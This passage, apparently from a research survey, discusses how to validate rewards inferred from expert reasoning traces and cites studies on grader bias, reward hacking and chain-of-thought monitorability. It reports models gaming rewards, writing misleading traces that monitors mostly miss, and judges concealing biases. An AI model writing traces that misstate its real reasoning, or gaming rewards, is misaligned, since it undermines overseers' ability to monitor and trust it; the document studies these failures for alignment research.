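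- *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) varies the style of student answers while keeping the content the same. Informal or non-native phrasing barely affected the marks for mathematics and programming but lowered them severely for essays. Most of the mathematics marks were nearly perfect, which left little room for a difference.
- *QEDBENCH* (2026) examines whether models favour university-level proofs by models from the same family. After adjusting for the marks human experts gave, the effect was small, and much smaller than the models' general tendency to mark too generously.

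If inferred rewards behave like these graders, style will matter most in fields where no program can check the answer.

The inferred reward may be invalid even when the author stays the same. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models trained on step labels often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. It partly attributes this to the training data, where correct steps outnumber incorrect ones even in many failed solutions.

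### Asking experts who wrote none of the training data

The inferred reward may reflect the habits of the experts who wrote the training solutions, so their agreement with it is weak evidence. Outside experts are a better check, provided they don't grade solutions by how closely they resemble a reference. In *QEDBENCH*, two specialists graded each problem's proofs where possible, and a third settled disagreements. They were told to give full credit for any complete proof, including one that used an unfamiliar method.

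An inferred reward may rank traces as the expert would, but not for the expert's reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) tested models that compare two responses and write a critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the response people preferred but gave a flawed critique in 26% of cases, and a smaller model did so in 44%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged which critiques were flawed, including its own, by comparing them with human ones. This mismatch was very rare in mathematics, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of reaching a correct answer by invalid reasoning.

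That explanation depends on the problems. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 22, a model trained only on valid traces wrote invalid ones for 31.6% of its correct answers to the hardest problems. Over half of these invalid traces had correct grammar and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, so a reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would have missed the errors.

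An inferred reward is a number without a critique, so researchers can test it by asking experts to mark the steps they object to and checking whether the score falls there. R-AIRL's scores often fall near an altered number, but detecting a missing consideration is a harder test. A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the reward is wrong, because behaviour alone doesn't determine the score of each step.

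### Showing experts what the reward prefers

Another test is to sample many traces, pick those the reward scores highest, and ask the experts whose solutions trained the reward whether they would want a colleague to reason that way. Picking the best of $N$ samples moves the policy's distribution by a KL divergence of at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. The test therefore also previews, with little compute, what training against the reward would encourage.

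The experts shouldn't know who wrote each trace. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), language models acting as judges favoured responses labelled as coming from an expert, then a human, then a language model. Their written explanations almost never mentioned the label. Human experts might have a similar bias, and asking them for their reasons might not reveal it.

Polished writing can also hide bad reasoning. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), 16 of the 20 proofs with the largest grading disagreements had a sophisticated presentation but a fundamental error. The paper's automatic grader also gave nearly zero to some solutions that began badly and then restarted with a complete proof, although human graders judge the final argument. Experts should therefore review some low-scoring traces too, or they will never see good reasoning that received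 a low reward.

There seems to be no published case of experts reviewing the highest-scoring traces of a reward inferred from their own solutions.

### Changing the problem

Fanconi and colleagues tested their rewards on new kinds of problem. They used rewards learned from one dataset to choose among 16 traces for each question in another. The choice beat a random one in all 18 combinations, including those that used the same dataset for both. With a critic based on Llama, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 12.1 points whether the reward was learned from GSM8K or from medical exam questions.

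This is good evidence that the reward isn't just memorised phrases from one dataset. But a reward is unlikely to learn the standards of school arithmetic from medical questions, so it probably responds to something more general, such as whether the trace is coherent. That fits the middle column of the table of predictions better than the last.

A more specific test would change which considerations matter. Suppose one question concerns a drug that the kidneys clear and another a drug that only the liver clears. A reward that captured the pharmacist's reasoning would score a check of kidney function much higher in the first question than in the second, while one that had learned to give high scores to the words "kidney function" would score it the same in both.

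### After training against the reward

A reward can pass these tests on existing traces but fail once a model optimises it. In some runs by Fanconi and colleagues, the learned reward rose while accuracy did not. This happened more often when they scored every token. They also point out that a critic's failure to distinguish the policy from the expert is a good sign only if accuracy also rises.

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes an example of such a failure. Models trained with a process reward for maths problems with images learned to give short answers and cautious analyses. They typically went through the given conditions thoroughly, which the reward favoured, and then made a wrong decision.

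In a field without a verifier, there is no accuracy figure to check the inferred reward against, so outside experts would have to rate traces from before and after training without knowing which were which. If the reward rose and their ratings didn't, the model would have learned to satisfy the reward without reasoning better.

### Does a reward for reasoning make the text less honest?

A process reward scores the reasoning a model writes, whether or not the model uses that reasoning to reach its answer. A model could earn the reward for checking kidney function by writing that it had checked, then recommend the standard dose for every patient. The trace would contain the intended reasoning but give a false account of how the model chose the dose.

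*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) raises the general concern that rewarding a model's reasoning trace could make the trace less monitorable. A trace is *monitorable* if a person or another model can use it to detect what the model is doing, including misbehaviour. When the reward depends only on the output, a model gains nothing directly by making its trace look good, but rewarding the trace could change that. The paper doesn't treat a loss of monitorability as certain and calls for more research on the tradeoffs.

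A trace can be misleading even when the reward does not depend on it. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026), the reward depended only on outputs but contradicted the stated task, for example by favoring answers that exceeded a word limit. The models learned to exceed the limit while their traces still discussed how to stay within it. Another model that read the traces flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited such rewards.

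There is also some evidence that a limited amount of this training does little harm. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's analysis of models it had accidentally trained with rewards that depended on their reasoning text. OpenAI concluded that substantial effects were unlikely, and the reviewer thought OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The accident is weaker evidence about a process reward that a developer applies deliberately throughout training.

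The best reply to the objection is that developers can also train the connection between a trace and the output. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) added a training stage that increases the *mutual information* between the two, meaning how much a reader can learn about the output from the trace. This restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three models whose traces earlier training had made less informative. It also improved models without this loss.

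The method could make a process reward safer, but an informative trace can still contain the wrong reasons. For the pharmacist's check, a developer could change the patient's kidney function in the question and see whether the dose changes as the trace implies. This test should not be part of the reward, because a model trained to pass it could learn to respond correctly to that one change while ignoring the rest of its trace.
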